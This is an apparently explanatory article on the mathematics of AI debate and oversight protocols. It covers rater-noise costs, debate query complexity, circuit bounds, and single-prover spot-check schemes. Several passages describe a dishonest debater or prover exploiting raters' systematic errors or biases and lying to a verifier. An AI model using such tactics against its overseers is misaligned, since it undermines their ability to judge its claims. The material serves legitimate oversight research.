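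The formula for r shows how large this fixed number is. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million. All 20 million answers concern the same question. At a minute each, one rater working full time would need about 160 years to supply them. The number of queries grows with the square of K, so ten times the K means a hundred times as many answers:

| Computation | K | Answers needed on the disputed question |
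|---|---|---|
| One judgement chosen at random | about 1 | about 20 million |
| Majority vote with 60% expected to say yes | about 10 | about 2 billion |
| 1,000 answers that must all be yes | about 1,000 | about 20 trillion |

Debate isn't worth using for these three computations. The verifier can run the first directly with one human answer and the third with 1,000. For the majority vote, the verifier could put about 230 randomly chosen questions to raters and be right 99% of the time. The protocol can help only with long computations that have no such shortcut. With K = 1, such a computation would need more than 20 million judgement steps before debate used fewer human answers than a single direct run.

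Repeating the debate to make the majority verdict reliable multiplies the number of human answers needed. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 3/5, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong majority verdict after m debates to at most e^(−0.02m). This drops below 1% at about 230 debates, which could require 4.6 billion answers in total. An exact calculation shows that about 130 debates are enough. The number of answers is still a worst case, because the verifier polls people only when Bob stops a debate, which would rarely happen between two honest debaters.

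These figures reflect the proof more than debate itself, because the proof's constants are far from the best possible. Replacing the Chernoff bound with Hoeffding's inequality cuts the poll by a factor of six, to about 3.3 million answers when K = 1. Also setting d to 20K instead of 150K reduces it to about 59,000. The rest of the proof still works unchanged, with a completeness of about 0.59 and a soundness of about 0.44. Better analysis would probably lower the number of answers further, but that number would still grow with K² under this proof.

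With K = 1 and the published constants, an honest Alice also has to predict the share of raters who say yes to within about a tenth of a percentage point at every step. If she is off by half a percentage point on one question out of a million, Bob can stop the debate there and will probably win. In the proof, she reaches this accuracy by predicting about 80 million answers for each step of a million-step computation. A model that could estimate the probability directly with the same accuracy would not need these repeated predictions.

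### The machine-checked proof

Software has also checked a version of the theorem. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code that accompanies the paper, contains a proof in Lean 4 that the protocol gives the right answer with the required probability. Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The proof does not cover memory use, and it counts only oracle queries as time. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, not for all inputs at once, which makes the result slightly stronger.

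The protocol in the Lean code takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the two debaters, and its numerical constants differ from the printed ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formalised constants. The 20 million above comes from the printed protocol, so it gives an order of magnitude for the published proof, not a settled figure. Irving (2023) announced the code to other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, where he described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

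A machine-checked proof rules out mistakes in the mathematics, but it cannot establish the assumption that human raters' judgements behave like independent draws from a fixed probability.

### Questions with a clear majority

A large panel is needed mainly for questions on which raters are divided and the result depends on the exact split. If raters largely agree on every question, a much smaller panel is enough.

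If at least 90% of raters give the same answer to each question that can come up, one can treat the majority answer as correct and use the simple cross-examination protocol, with the verifier asking five raters instead of one. The majority of the five matches the majority of all raters at least 99% of the time, so the honest side wins with that probability however long the computation is. The debaters only have to know which answer most raters would give. This works even for the unanimous checklist, which has a huge K before one takes majorities.

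Bob chooses the question, however, and will look for the one on which people are most evenly split. A long computation is likely to contain at least one question on which they are almost evenly divided. With 60% agreement, the panel has to grow to about 130 raters to stay as reliable, and with 51% to about 13,500. The panel has to be large enough for the most evenly split question, and nobody may know in advance how close that split is.

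A developer can also build panels into the instructions the debaters follow. This matters in Theorem 7.2, which covers random answers when Alice must also supply the witness. The checking procedure must accept some witness with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is true, and reject every witness with probability at least 2/3 if it is false. The resource requirements and probabilities are the same as in Theorem 6.2, with K measuring how fragile the checking procedure is.

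In the example of a contract with 3,000 sentences, the procedure checks whether each sentence is harmless. Suppose raters object to a harmless sentence once in a thousand times. If the procedure uses one rater per sentence and requires every answer to be yes, a contract with only harmless sentences passes about 5% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply. If it takes the majority of five answers for each sentence, the same contract passes more than 99.99% of the time, and K falls from as much as 3,000 to about 20. The computation becomes five times as long, but only the debaters do the extra work.

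### When raters agree and are wrong

Panels and repeated polls reduce the effect of noise, which makes raters answer the same question differently, but they don't correct systematic error, where most raters give the same wrong answer. If 80% of people misread a double negative in a contract, a poll of five people will probably give the wrong reading, and a poll of 20 million almost certainly will.

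Under the theorems, this does not count as an error, because they define the correct result as the one the machine would reach with the oracle's answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate in general treats human judgements as defining what is correct. In the proofs, an "honest" Alice accurately reports what raters would say, so when raters misread the double negative, she has to report their reading. If she reports what the clause means instead, Bob can dispute that step, and the raters will side with him.

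As in the one-query protocols, a dishonest Bob needs only one such error. Suppose a computation contains 1,000 judgement queries, and raters give an answer the debaters don't expect on each query with probability 1%, independently of the other queries. On average, raters will give ten unexpected answers, and the chance that they give none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If Bob has learned where raters go wrong and Alice hasn't, repeating the debate doesn't help her, because he can point to the same entry every time.

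If both debaters know about the ten errors, Alice can put the raters' answers in her transcript and survive any challenge. Whether her conclusion is true then depends on how the computation uses those answers. If the question is whether most of 1,000 studies are sound, and 700 are, ten wrong answers don't change the conclusion. But if the question is whether all 1,000 clauses of a treaty are harmless, and one is harmful, a single wrong answer about that clause can make the conclusion false.

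A small Lipschitz constant limits the effect of many slight shifts in the probabilities, but it does not protect against systematic errors. A systematic error moves one probability most of the way from 0 to 1, and the bound then allows the output to change completely. The contract procedure with panels of five tolerates a lot of noise, but not a mistake that most raters share. To survive such mistakes, a computation must give the same output even when a small fraction of the answers are replaced outright. *How to Avoid Debate* uses this kind of robust computation for proofs with a single AI model.

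Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that human judgement is fallible and that a reward model, which is trained to imitate human ratings, would add its own flaws. They think allowing random answers only partly solves this, and ask whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some queries wrongly. In one version of the problem they suggest, the errors can fall on any small set of queries. In the other, the set is chosen at random, but the answers on it can be anything.

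Random rater errors are easier to analyse than errors that debaters learn to exploit, but they are probably less realistic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same pressure exists in debate, because both models train on the raters' verdicts. Each time raters accept a certain kind of false step, training rewards the dishonest debater for using it. Raters who are wrong on 1% of everyday questions may therefore be wrong far more often on the questions that trained debaters give them.

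Human errors also follow patterns that a debater can learn. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they oversee models more capable than themselves. A rater who already leans towards an answer may accept weak steps that support it and object to good steps that don't. Because these errors all favour the same answer, they might break a computation that could withstand the same number of scattered mistakes.

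Debate may correct some errors as well as exploit them. In the theoretical model a rater answers the disputed query without help, but in practice the two debaters could argue for yes or no. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for specialist knowledge. Debate helped human judges correct their judgements, but results for AI judges varied. In one condition, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from about 85% to 79%, although the drop was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. A developer who replaces human raters with a model to save money could therefore lose the correction that people provide.

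### Making room for mistakes

Zhang and colleagues allow for human error in their method. A person questions a single AI model about a claim and checks its answers one by one. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. Whoever applies the method has to supply, for each check, a limit on how often a false claim can pass it and a limit on how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

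This creates a trade-off that is absent from the debate theorems. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also less likely to accept a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and the person judges a true claim correctly 98% of the time on each check. Seven checks bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, but they also reduce the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one to about 87%. With twenty checks it would be about 67%. Accuracy would probably also fall below 98% as checks are added, because people get tired and a fixed amount of effort has to be divided among more checks.

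Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks are better than one large one. In their matrix multiplication example, five small random checks meet both error targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same effort does not. They assumed the mental load of each check instead of measuring it, and their simulations used a language model in place of the person, so the human error rates remain unknown. Their guarantee also depends on knowing how often a check lets a false claim through. That is possible for the claim that a conference schedule has no clashes, because checking one of J requirements at random finds an existing clash with probability at least 1/J. No comparable figure exists for a rater's opinion on whether a clause is harmful.

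Another proposal keeps the two debaters and gives Bob more power. Before the debate, he marks a small fraction ε of all possible questions as unreliable. Whenever the verifier asks a marked question, Bob may replace the raters' answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Bob could not write out his choice for every possible question, but a saved copy of him could replace the written list. The verifier would ask the copy whether a question is marked, and test it on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. Nobody has yet shown that this works when the debaters' time is limited.

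The rule also has to specify which questions the fraction refers to. Suppose raters are wrong on 1% of the questions that people ordinarily meet. Alice might steer the debate so that every question falls within that 1%, and an allowance based on ordinary questions would then offer little protection. Developers could instead collect the questions that trained debaters ask and base the allowance on those, but they would still have to find out how often raters get them wrong. For a sample of the questions, they could give teams of experts much more time and compare the experts' answers with the raters'. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes reliable human input on the relevant questions, and this measurement would be one way to test that assumption. It would take far more work than a single human judgement, and developers would have to repeat it as the debaters learned to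 ask new questions.

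## How much of the debate must the judge read?

A verifier that asks a human rater only one question still needs to know which question to ask. In the cross-examination protocol, Bob provides this by pointing to an entry in Alice's transcript. If the transcript has T entries, his pointer takes about log T bits, because a shorter one could not distinguish all T entries. The pointer is 12 bits long for a contract of 3,000 sentences and 22 bits long for one of three million, but the rater judges at most one sentence in either case. The amount the verifier reads can therefore grow with the length of the work while the number of human judgements stays constant.

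*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the **debate query complexity** of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to inspect to decide it correctly. The paper calls each inspected bit a query. Unlike a judgement query, it doesn't need a person to answer it, because the verifier just looks up a 0 or a 1 that is already there.

In this model, a problem is a function f that maps each n-bit input to yes or no. Both debaters see the input and take turns writing bits. The verifier then reads some bits of the input and the debate, choosing each position based on what it has already read, and names a winner. The honest side must win every time. The measure of difficulty is the total number of bits the verifier reads from the input and the debate, regardless of the debate's length or the debaters' computing time.

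### Pointing at one gate

One upper bound comes from applying the cross-examination protocol to a circuit. A circuit is a fixed diagram of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Both debaters and the verifier know the diagram.

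Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one of them. The verifier reads his pointer, which takes log(size) bits, and then three more bits: the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the three values break the gate's rule, or if he pointed to the final gate and its value isn't the answer Alice is defending. Otherwise Alice wins. The debate query complexity of f is therefore at most log(size) + 3, so doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to this bound.

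The honest side always wins, by the same argument as for a written transcript. The wiring is common knowledge, so Bob can't cheat by misleading the verifier about which values the disputed gate depends on, which was possible in the transcript version.

### Following a path to one input

Another protocol works better for some shallow circuits. Suppose a bid for a public contract is valid if the firm has either registration or a local partner, and either insurance or a bank guarantee. Alice says the bid is valid and Bob says it isn't. Bob points to the requirement he thinks the firm fails, say the second. Alice then points to the bank guarantee. The verifier reads Bob's choice, Alice's choice and the one bit recording whether a guarantee exists, and ignores the other three facts about the firm.

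The debaters walk down the circuit from the output. At an AND gate, the debater who says the value is 0 points to an input that should also be 0. At an OR gate, the debater who says the value is 1 points to an input that should also be 1. An honest debater can always find such an input, because an AND gate with value 0 has at least one input with value 0, and an OR gate with value 1 has at least one input with value 1. The verifier reads one bit for each layer and then the input bit at the end of the path, for a total of depth + 1 bits.

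Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this game from Karchmer and Wigderson. In the original game, one player holds an input for which f is 0, the other holds an input for which f is 1, and they have to find a position where the inputs differ. The smallest number of bits they must exchange equals the depth of the shallowest AND/OR circuit for f.

The path protocol saves at most two bits compared with the pointer protocol. A circuit of depth d has fewer than 2^d gates that affect the output, so pointing at a gate takes at most d + 3 bits, while following a path takes d + 1. The path protocol takes fewer bits when the circuit branches almost as fully as its depth allows. When the circuit is deep and narrow, the pointer protocol can take far fewer. For example, if a circuit for 1,000 input bits has a million gates and a depth of 1,000, following a path takes 1,001 bits and pointing takes 23. The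 path protocol does keep the debate itself short, since Alice doesn't have to write out a million values.

### Why fewer than log n bits are not enough

Suppose that for each input position, there is some input where changing that bit alone changes the answer. A verifier that reads k bits always starts at the same position. It then reads one of two positions, depending on the first bit, then one of four, depending on the first two bits, and so on. Over all possible inputs and debates, it can therefore read at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 different positions.

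If some input bit isn't among these positions, changing it doesn't affect the moves available to the debaters or the verdict of any debate, so the side that could force a win still can. The answer then cannot depend on that bit, which contradicts the assumption. So 2^k − 1 must be at least n, and k must be greater than log n, however long the debate is and however skilled the debaters are.

Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is a good test case because flipping any bit always changes the answer. For a 1,024-bit input, log n is 10. A verifier that reads 10 bits can reach at most 1,023 positions, one too few, so it has to read at least 11.

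For the upper bound, a circuit can compute parity with 1,023 XOR operations, where the XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With four gates per XOR, the circuit has 4,092 gates, so the pointer takes 12 bits and the verifier reads 15. Three gates per XOR are enough, but the resulting 3,069 gates still need a 12-bit pointer, so the total stays at 15. Morizumi (2015), in *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits*, recounts Schnorr's proof that no circuit can use fewer gates if XOR is not itself a gate. Morizumi also proved that extra guessed bits, which Alice could supply in a debate, do not reduce the number of gates.

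The verifier can read slightly fewer bits if XOR counts as a single gate, which the pointing argument allows. Alice then writes the running parity after each input bit, Bob names the place where it goes wrong, and the verifier reads 10 + 3 = 13 bits. The true minimum for 1,024 bits is therefore 11, 12 or 13. The path protocol is a poor choice here because no single input determines the value of an XOR gate. Each XOR has to become two layers of AND and OR gates, so ten levels of XOR make 20 layers.

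| Circuit for 1,024 input bits | Gates | Layers | Bits read when pointing at a gate | Bits read when following a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree of alternating AND and OR gates | 1,023 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Parity with three or four gates per XOR | 3,069 or 4,092 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Parity with XOR as a single gate | 1,023 | 10 | 13 | not applicable |

For the tree in the first row, the path protocol meets the lower bound exactly.

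### Reading at random

A verifier saves little reading by choosing its positions at random and accepting an occasional wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if every input bit matters, a randomised verifier that is right with probability at least 2/3 must still read at least log n − 3 bits in the worst case.

The proof constructs one debate that fits two inputs with opposite answers. For any position, say bit 500, it starts with two inputs that differ only there, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. Alice argues for yes and writes what she would honestly write on the yes-input, while Bob argues for no and writes what he would honestly write on the no-input. Each responds to what the other has actually written. The honest debater has to win, which is Alice if the real input is the yes-input and Bob if it is the no-input. The debate is the same in both cases,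 so a verifier that doesn't read bit 500 of the input gives the same verdict on both inputs and is wrong on one of them.

Suppose we pick one of the n positions at random, and then one of its two inputs. A verifier without randomness that reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 positions. It misses the decisive bit at least 7/8 of the time and is then wrong in half the cases, so its error rate is at least 7/16. A randomised verifier is a random mixture of such verifiers and does no better on average. Since 7/16 is more than the permitted 1/3, the verifier must read at least log n − 3 bits.

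For 1,024 bits this gives a minimum of 7, compared with 11 for a verifier that doesn't use randomness. Randomness reduces the number of bits the verifier must read by at most log N + 10, where N is the combined length of the input and the debate. The proof takes a majority vote over many fixed ways of reading the debate, then has Alice and Bob argue about the vote count as they would about any other circuit.

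These results are consistent with the busy voter of Condon and colleagues, who reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. That voter also sees the whole input, and those bits are not counted, whereas debate query complexity counts every input bit the verifier reads. The voter decides where to look in the debate by flipping about log n coins, so nobody has to tell it which bits to read.

### What logarithmic reading can decide

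The bound log(size) + 3 is useful for problems with small circuits. Many problems have no known small circuit, but debate can still decide some of them while the judge reads very little. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that O(log n) inspected bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using polynomial memory. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer also receives advice, a string of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

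The proof that O(log n) bits suffice for every problem in this class starts from the theorem of Irving and colleagues that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide everything in PSPACE. Their judge may read the whole debate. We can write the judge's procedure as a circuit of polynomial size, whose inputs are the bits of the original input and of the debate, with any advice built into the circuit. Alice and Bob first hold the debate as before. Alice then writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, and Bob points to one. The new verifier checks only that gate, so if the circuit has n^c gates, it reads at most c log n + 3 bits.

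Repeating this on the new verifier would not reduce the reading further. A verifier that reads k bits may need a circuit of about 2^k gates, so another round would increase the number of bits read from k to about k + 3.

In the other direction, suppose a verifier reads at most a log n bits, for some constant a. There are then fewer than n^a positions it could ever read, so most of a very long debate cannot affect the verdict. The unread rounds can be cut, but later moves may depend on them, so the honest debater plays as if the opponent had written 0 in each missing round. This still wins, because an honest strategy wins against every opponent, including one who did write 0. The shortened debate has polynomial length.

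The verifier also fits into a polynomial-sized table, which serves as the advice. For each possible string of bits read so far, the table lists the next position to read or the winner to declare. A computer with polynomial memory can then work out who wins by searching all possible debates one branch at a time.

The theorem would be false without the advice. One counterexample is the function that outputs yes on every input of length n if the nth computer program eventually halts, and no otherwise. For each n, the answer is the same for every input, so some verifier is always right without reading anything. No computer can work out the correct answer for every n, but one bit of advice for each length supplies it.

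For an input of n = one million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 inspected bits, regardless of how complex the problem is. That is optimistic as an upper bound, because 20 is roughly log n, the minimum for any verifier if every input bit matters. The number of bits proven to be enough depends on the size of the judge's circuit. The verifier reads 27 bits if the circuit has ten gates per input bit, and 63 if it has n³ gates. Both are still very small compared with a million.

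Most functions are outside PSPACE/poly. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, but far fewer tables describing verifiers that read few bits. Counting these tables shows that for almost every function, the verifier must inspect roughly n − log n bits, nearly the whole input. Debate saves reading on problems with some structure for Alice and Bob to argue about.

### The link to circuit size

Some practical problems may need noticeably more reading than log n, but proving this for a specific problem would settle a question that has been open in complexity theory for decades.

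A proof that some problem in NP has debate query complexity of at least log n + 6 would imply that every circuit for the problem needs at least 8n gates (ignoring the rounding of pointers to whole bits). This is because the upper bound is log(size) + 3, so log(size) would have to be at least log n + 3. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n, for circuits without XOR gates. For circuits with any two-input gates, Li and Yang (*3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, 2021) proved a bound of 3.1n minus a term that becomes negligible for large n.

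These numbers are small. Li and Yang point out that almost every function needs on the order of 2^n/n gates, but nobody knows whether any explicit function, such as one in NP, needs more than 10n. The usual method, gate elimination, fixes one input bit so that a few gates become redundant, removes them, and repeats with the next bit. For parity it removes three gates each time, which gives Schnorr's bound of 3(n − 1). Each input bit accounts for only a few gates, so the bounds stay proportional to n.

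No one has proved that any problem in NP requires inspecting more than about log n + 7 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find the link to circuit bounds exciting because the number of bits a verifier must read is a question about information that doesn't involve circuits. A fairly modest lower bound for one function would be a breakthrough. They acknowledge that such bounds may be as hard to prove as the circuit bounds they imply. For people who design debates, the link mainly means that they shouldn't expect a proof soon that some useful task requires reading much more than log n bits.

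### What the count leaves out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present debate query complexity as a measure of how much work human oversight takes. It measures that work only if a person does the reading, but their model contains no human judgement oracle. Every gate follows a fixed rule, and software can read a pointer and check a gate instantly.

The upper bound extends easily to human judgement. Some gates in the circuit can stand for questions of up to l bits that only a person can answer. The verifier then reads Bob's pointer, the l bits of the question and the answer Alice predicted, and puts the question to a rater. With a million gates and a 500-bit question, the verifier reads 521 bits, nearly all of them the question, and needs one human answer. This is lower than the O(l log T) in the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the wiring is fixed and Bob doesn't have to list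 any other positions. How human judgement affects the number of bits in general, including the lower bounds, remains open.

The number of bits a judge reads is also a poor measure of human effort. A person can read the words "sentence 1,742" in a second but may need an hour to decide whether that sentence is harmful.

The debaters in the model have unlimited computing power. An honest debater needs little of it when a small circuit for the problem is available, since it only has to evaluate the circuit. For the harder problems in PSPACE, the best known strategies can take exponential time, and nobody has shown that O(log n) inspected bits would still be enough for debaters with realistic limits.

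The PSPACE/poly theorem also requires Alice to write out the judge's own computation gate by gate. If the judge were a language model whose verdict took 10^15 gates, Alice would have to write down 10^15 values, even though Bob's pointer would need only 50 bits. A human judge has no circuit for Alice to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such opaque judges as an open problem.

They also did not test the theory on language models, and they ask whether real debates would show the same logarithmic growth. In a circuit, the only context for a gate is its two inputs. In a real debate, Bob would probably quote a sentence instead of giving its number, and a judge might have to read several pages around it to understand it.

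## Why two competing AIs, and when would one suffice?

Every protocol so far relies on Bob to tell the verifier where to look. Running him roughly doubles the computing required, and the guarantees against false claims hold only if he looks for flaws and reports them. Complexity theorists have long known how to do without him when the computation is fully specified, meaning the verifier has its complete code. Alice alone then makes a claim and answers the verifier's questions about it. Theorists call her an untrusted prover because the verifier has to reach the right verdict even if she lies.

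The theorem IP = PSPACE means that a polynomial-time verifier can exchange messages with one prover of unlimited power to check any computation that uses polynomial memory. The PCP theorem means that anyone can encode the solution to an NP problem so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fair chance of noticing if the solution is wrong.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate between unlimited debaters also reaches PSPACE, so for these problems a second AI does not extend what the verifier can check. In the later interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, an honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier's time grows almost linearly with the input's length if the circuit being checked is not too deep. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that related cryptographic proofs, called SNARKs, are already widely used.

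### Why a black box breaks these proofs

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into arithmetic. It replaces "x AND y" with xy, and "x OR y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the same results as AND and OR when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also work for other numbers. The whole computation becomes a polynomial over a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

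Alice makes claims about such polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 in one variable agree on at most 1,000 points. If the field has 10^18 elements, a false claim therefore passes a random test with probability at most 10^−15.

At the end, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at a random point itself. For an AND gate with x = 7 and y = 12, it calculates 7 × 12 = 84. But suppose the step asks a rater whether a clause is harmful. The clause is encoded as a string of bits, so the verifier would have to ask about a clause whose first bit is 7 and whose second is 12, and no such clause exists. A rater could still answer, but the answer would not have to fit their answers about real clauses, and the test depends on that fit.

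A result **relativizes** if it still holds when every party can query the same black box, whatever the box contains. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativize, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, citing Chang and colleagues (1994) and Fortnow (1994).

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argues, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Developers can put questions to people, but they don't have human judgement as a circuit and can't evaluate it at arbitrary points of a field. Relativizing isn't enough to make a result useful, and the rule doesn't cover tasks that software can check. For example, Amit and colleagues train "self-proving models" that give an answer together with an interactive proof of it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that this method is for computations that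 already have such proofs.

### One hidden "no"

A short counting argument shows that a cleverer proof technique could not remove the difficulty in general. Suppose a contract is safe only if raters would call all N of its clauses harmless, and Alice claims that it is safe. The verifier can exchange any number of messages with her, but can ask raters about only q of the N clauses.

If the contract is safe, the verifier gets "yes" to each of its q questions and accepts. Suppose instead that raters would object to one clause, chosen at random. A dishonest Alice pretends that every answer is yes and sends exactly the messages she would send for a safe contract. The verifier sees a difference only if it asks about that clause, which happens with probability at most q/N.

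With 3,000 clauses and 30 questions, the verifier notices the flaw at most 1% of the time. It needs 1,500 questions for an even chance. (It could ask one rater whether any of the 3,000 clauses is harmful, but the rater would have to read them all, so this only moves the work into a longer question.)

Alice's lie takes no more computation than the truth, and she doesn't need to know which clause is harmful. So the verifier gains nothing by assuming she has limited computing power, or by using cryptography, which relies on that assumption.

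Bob solves the problem by naming the harmful clause. The verifier asks a rater about that clause and finds the flaw every time. Alice has no reason to name the clause when she claims that the contract is safe. If she wanted to prove that it was unsafe, she could name the clause herself, so the second AI is needed only to test the claim that there is no flaw.

The same count explains why IP and PSPACE can differ when machines can query an oracle. Suppose the question is whether the oracle says yes to all 2^n strings of n bits. For n = 100 there are more than 10^30 strings. A machine with polynomial memory can check them one by one, but a polynomial-time verifier can ask about only a tiny fraction of them. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, credit Fortnow and Sipser with the first oracle that separates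 the two classes. They also report that if coin flips determine the oracle's answers, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1.

Debate still works when the oracle is a black box, because the judge only asks it ordinary questions. Russell and Sundaram note that, relative to any oracle, two competing debaters and a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if the judge may read polynomially many bits of the debate.

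They also proved that under a tighter reading limit, where the judge may read only about n^k bits of the debate for some fixed k, there are almost certainly NP problems with a random oracle that debate cannot settle. The evidence for a "yes" may be a string of n^(2k) bits that the oracle approves, and a judge who reads n^k bits cannot learn which string to ask about. The judge therefore has to read at least the question, so questions of human judgement have no counterpart to the busy voter of Condon and colleagues, who reads a constant number of bits.

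Cryptographers face the same obstacle. They often want a short proof that someone has correctly checked other short proofs. The check may call a random oracle, an idealised source of random answers that everyone can query. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, explain that users then have to replace the oracle with a real function whose code is available, without a proof that this is safe. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no short proof system can cover all computations that query a random oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier can interact and the system only has to resist provers with limited computing power. They contrast this with other kinds of oracle, for which such proofs exist.

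### Spot checks for robust computations

The q/N bound applies when a single answer can decide the outcome. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT consider computations where this cannot happen. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If it makes 10,000 oracle queries and ε is 1%, any 100 answers can be wrong without changing the output.

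Their cryptographic protocol needs only Alice and the verifier:

1. Alice carries out the computation, predicts the raters' answers, and lists all N questions with their answers. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint, and that running the computation with the listed answers produces the listed questions and ends in yes.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. Alice reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the questions to raters. It rejects her claim if any answer differs from hers.

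The fingerprint comes from a hash tree. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the fingerprint, remains. To reveal an entry, Alice also sends the roughly log N neighbouring hashes that connect it to the fingerprint. She could change an entry without changing the fingerprint only by finding two strings with the same hash, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Like the separate copies in cross-examination, the fingerprint stops Alice adjusting her answers to the verifier's choice.

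The second step contains no black box, because the raters' supposed answers are now entries in a list. The verifier only needs to know that the rest of the computation follows from them. Alice can prove this with Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, which gives short proofs for any NP statement.

Suppose more than a fraction ε of Alice's answers are false. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all of the false ones is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 1/e², or about 13.5%. If at most a fraction ε are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. For ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 human answers, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten million. With 459 human answers, the chance of missing every false answer when more than 1% are false drops below 1%.

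This is consistent with the q/N bound. If one answer can reverse the output, the computation is ε-robust only for ε below 1/N, so the verifier would have to make more than 2N checks.

An honest Alice is also less likely to lose under random checks than against Bob. In the cross-examination protocol, a dishonest Bob can win by finding a single question on which she mispredicted the raters. If she mispredicts one question in 10,000, a verifier that makes 200 random checks finds a mistake only about 2% of the time.

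However, the proof assumes that each question has a fixed answer. If raters depart from the expected answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice passes all 200 checks with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. The verifier could instead allow a few mismatches. If the computation can tolerate 10% false answers, the verifier could make 200 checks and reject only if more than eight answers differ. It would then make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time in either direction. This version works only if the computation tolerates many more errors than raters make, and the published theorem doesn't cover it.

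### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi also give two protocols that use no cryptography and hold against provers with unlimited computing power. Both use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string and only has to reject strings that are far from every acceptable one. Here the string is the correct list of questions and answers. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that this list is far from any list that would lead to a yes, so the verifier needs to read only about 1/ε entries.

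The verifier has to get the entries from Alice, who might lie. Raters can check her answers, but she could still list the wrong questions and answer them correctly.

When the input determines all the questions in advance, a single AI can use an ordinary one-prover proof to show that it has listed the right ones. In the caffeine review, for example, the plan could be to ask raters whether each of the 400 studies has a clear flaw. But if the raters also have to say whether each sound study is more convincing than the previous sound one, the questions depend on earlier judgements about which studies are sound. The verifier then can't check the questions without involving the black box again.

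If Alice gave another proof of proximity for the earlier answers, it would show only that some list close to the correct one leads to her question. There may be many such lists. Changing a few answers doesn't change the final output, but it may well change an individual follow-up question. Alice could therefore use one list to justify one question and a different list to justify the next.

To prevent this, she first sends a checksum for each level of questions. The questions at one level depend only on answers from earlier levels. Two different lists that are both close to the correct one always have different checksums, so she has to stick to a single list. The verifier then works backwards from the last level to the first. With k levels, this takes about k times as many human answers. The cryptographic protocol needs no checksums because its fingerprint fixes the whole list at the start.

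### Oracles with algebraic structure

The second case in *How to Avoid Debate* allows any polynomial-sized computation but restricts the oracle. The oracle's answers must agree with a low-degree polynomial P over a large finite field, and the parties must be able to query P at any point of the field.

Alice encodes her list as two polynomials. The first, G, passes through the questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. The second, F, should give the answers, so F(z) should equal P(G(z)) for every z. She commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation ends in yes if its questions come from G and its answers from F. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks Alice for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that P(G(u)) equals F(u).

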